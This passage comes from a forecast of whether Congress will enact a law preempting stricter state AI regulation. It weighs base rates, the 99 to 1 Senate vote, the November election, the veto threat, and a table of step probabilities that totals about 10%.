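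The 2.5% base rate for AI bills is too low here because it describes a single bill, and any bill or clause could satisfy this question. The record of preemption gives another rough base rate. Since May 2025 its backers have made five serious attempts: the tax bill, the 2025 defence bill, the June 2026 draft, H.R. 9925 and the Senate talks of 2026. None has produced a law. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives the next attempt a 1 in 7 chance, or 14%. About 10% seems a reasonable starting point.

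The 99 to 1 vote should lower the forecast only slightly, even though it is the most quoted fact on the subject. Suppose the chance of a preemption statute is 5% if senators firmly oppose all preemption and 15% if they are evenly divided. If the two are equally likely, the forecast is 10%. With the illustrative likelihood ratio of 1.25, the vote raises the probability of firm opposition from 50% to 56%, which lowers the forecast to 9.4%.

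The vote may matter more for its influence on what Congress does next than as evidence of what Congress will do. Opponents can cite the tally to any senator who considers another ban on state AI laws, as the Center for American Progress did when the idea returned in November 2025. But the vote also left states free to keep passing those laws, and the more they pass, the more companies want one national rule. The first effect makes a ban less likely and the second makes it more likely, and nobody has measured either.

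Newer evidence deserves much more weight, above all the Democrats' victory in November and Maria Cantwell's coming role as committee chair. The leading bills leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift". Ted Lieu of California and the other co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy had rejected even the June draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

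The president's veto power is a reason to move the forecast in the other direction. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and welcomes that constraint. The veto threat makes a federal AI law less likely in 2027, but it also makes preemption more likely in any law that passes, because overriding state laws is the concession Trump and many Republicans want most.

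The table breaks the forecast into steps. The numbers are judgements, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preemption clause becomes law before the new Congress starts on 3 January | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Congress enacts a law on advanced AI during 2027 | 15% | 25% | 45% |
| If so, that law bars stricter state rules for developers | 15% | 30% | 45% |
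| A preemption clause becomes law in 2027 as part of some other bill | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Total chance of a qualifying statute | 2% | 10% | 25% |

The total is the second step multiplied by the third, plus the first and the fourth. In the central column that is 7.5% plus 2%, which rounds to 10%. The four judgements are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a fair range is about 4% to 20%.

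The 25% for a federal law on advanced AI is the most doubtful number. Anyone who fully trusted Hashim's post-election prediction would put it above 50%, and the narrower preemption in the predicted bill would also count as a yes. But Republican support was still thin in early December, and Congress usually passes more laws in the second year of its term than in the first.

The 30% chance that such a law would include preemption is a compromise between what the bills contain and what a deal would probably require. A forecaster who looked only at the bills would choose about 10%. One who thinks Trump will sign nothing without preemption would choose 60% or more, but should then lower the chance that any law passes, because many Democrats have called preemption a reason to refuse a deal.

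Some events would justify a big change in the forecast. If Cantwell and Cruz published a joint text that overrode stricter state laws, the forecast should rise to at least 30%. If Trump signed a law with a federal floor, it should fall to about 2%, because Congress would be unlikely to reopen the subject the same year. A 48 to 52 Senate vote on preemption would be worth studying senator by senator. Another 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium with nothing attached should hardly change the forecast.
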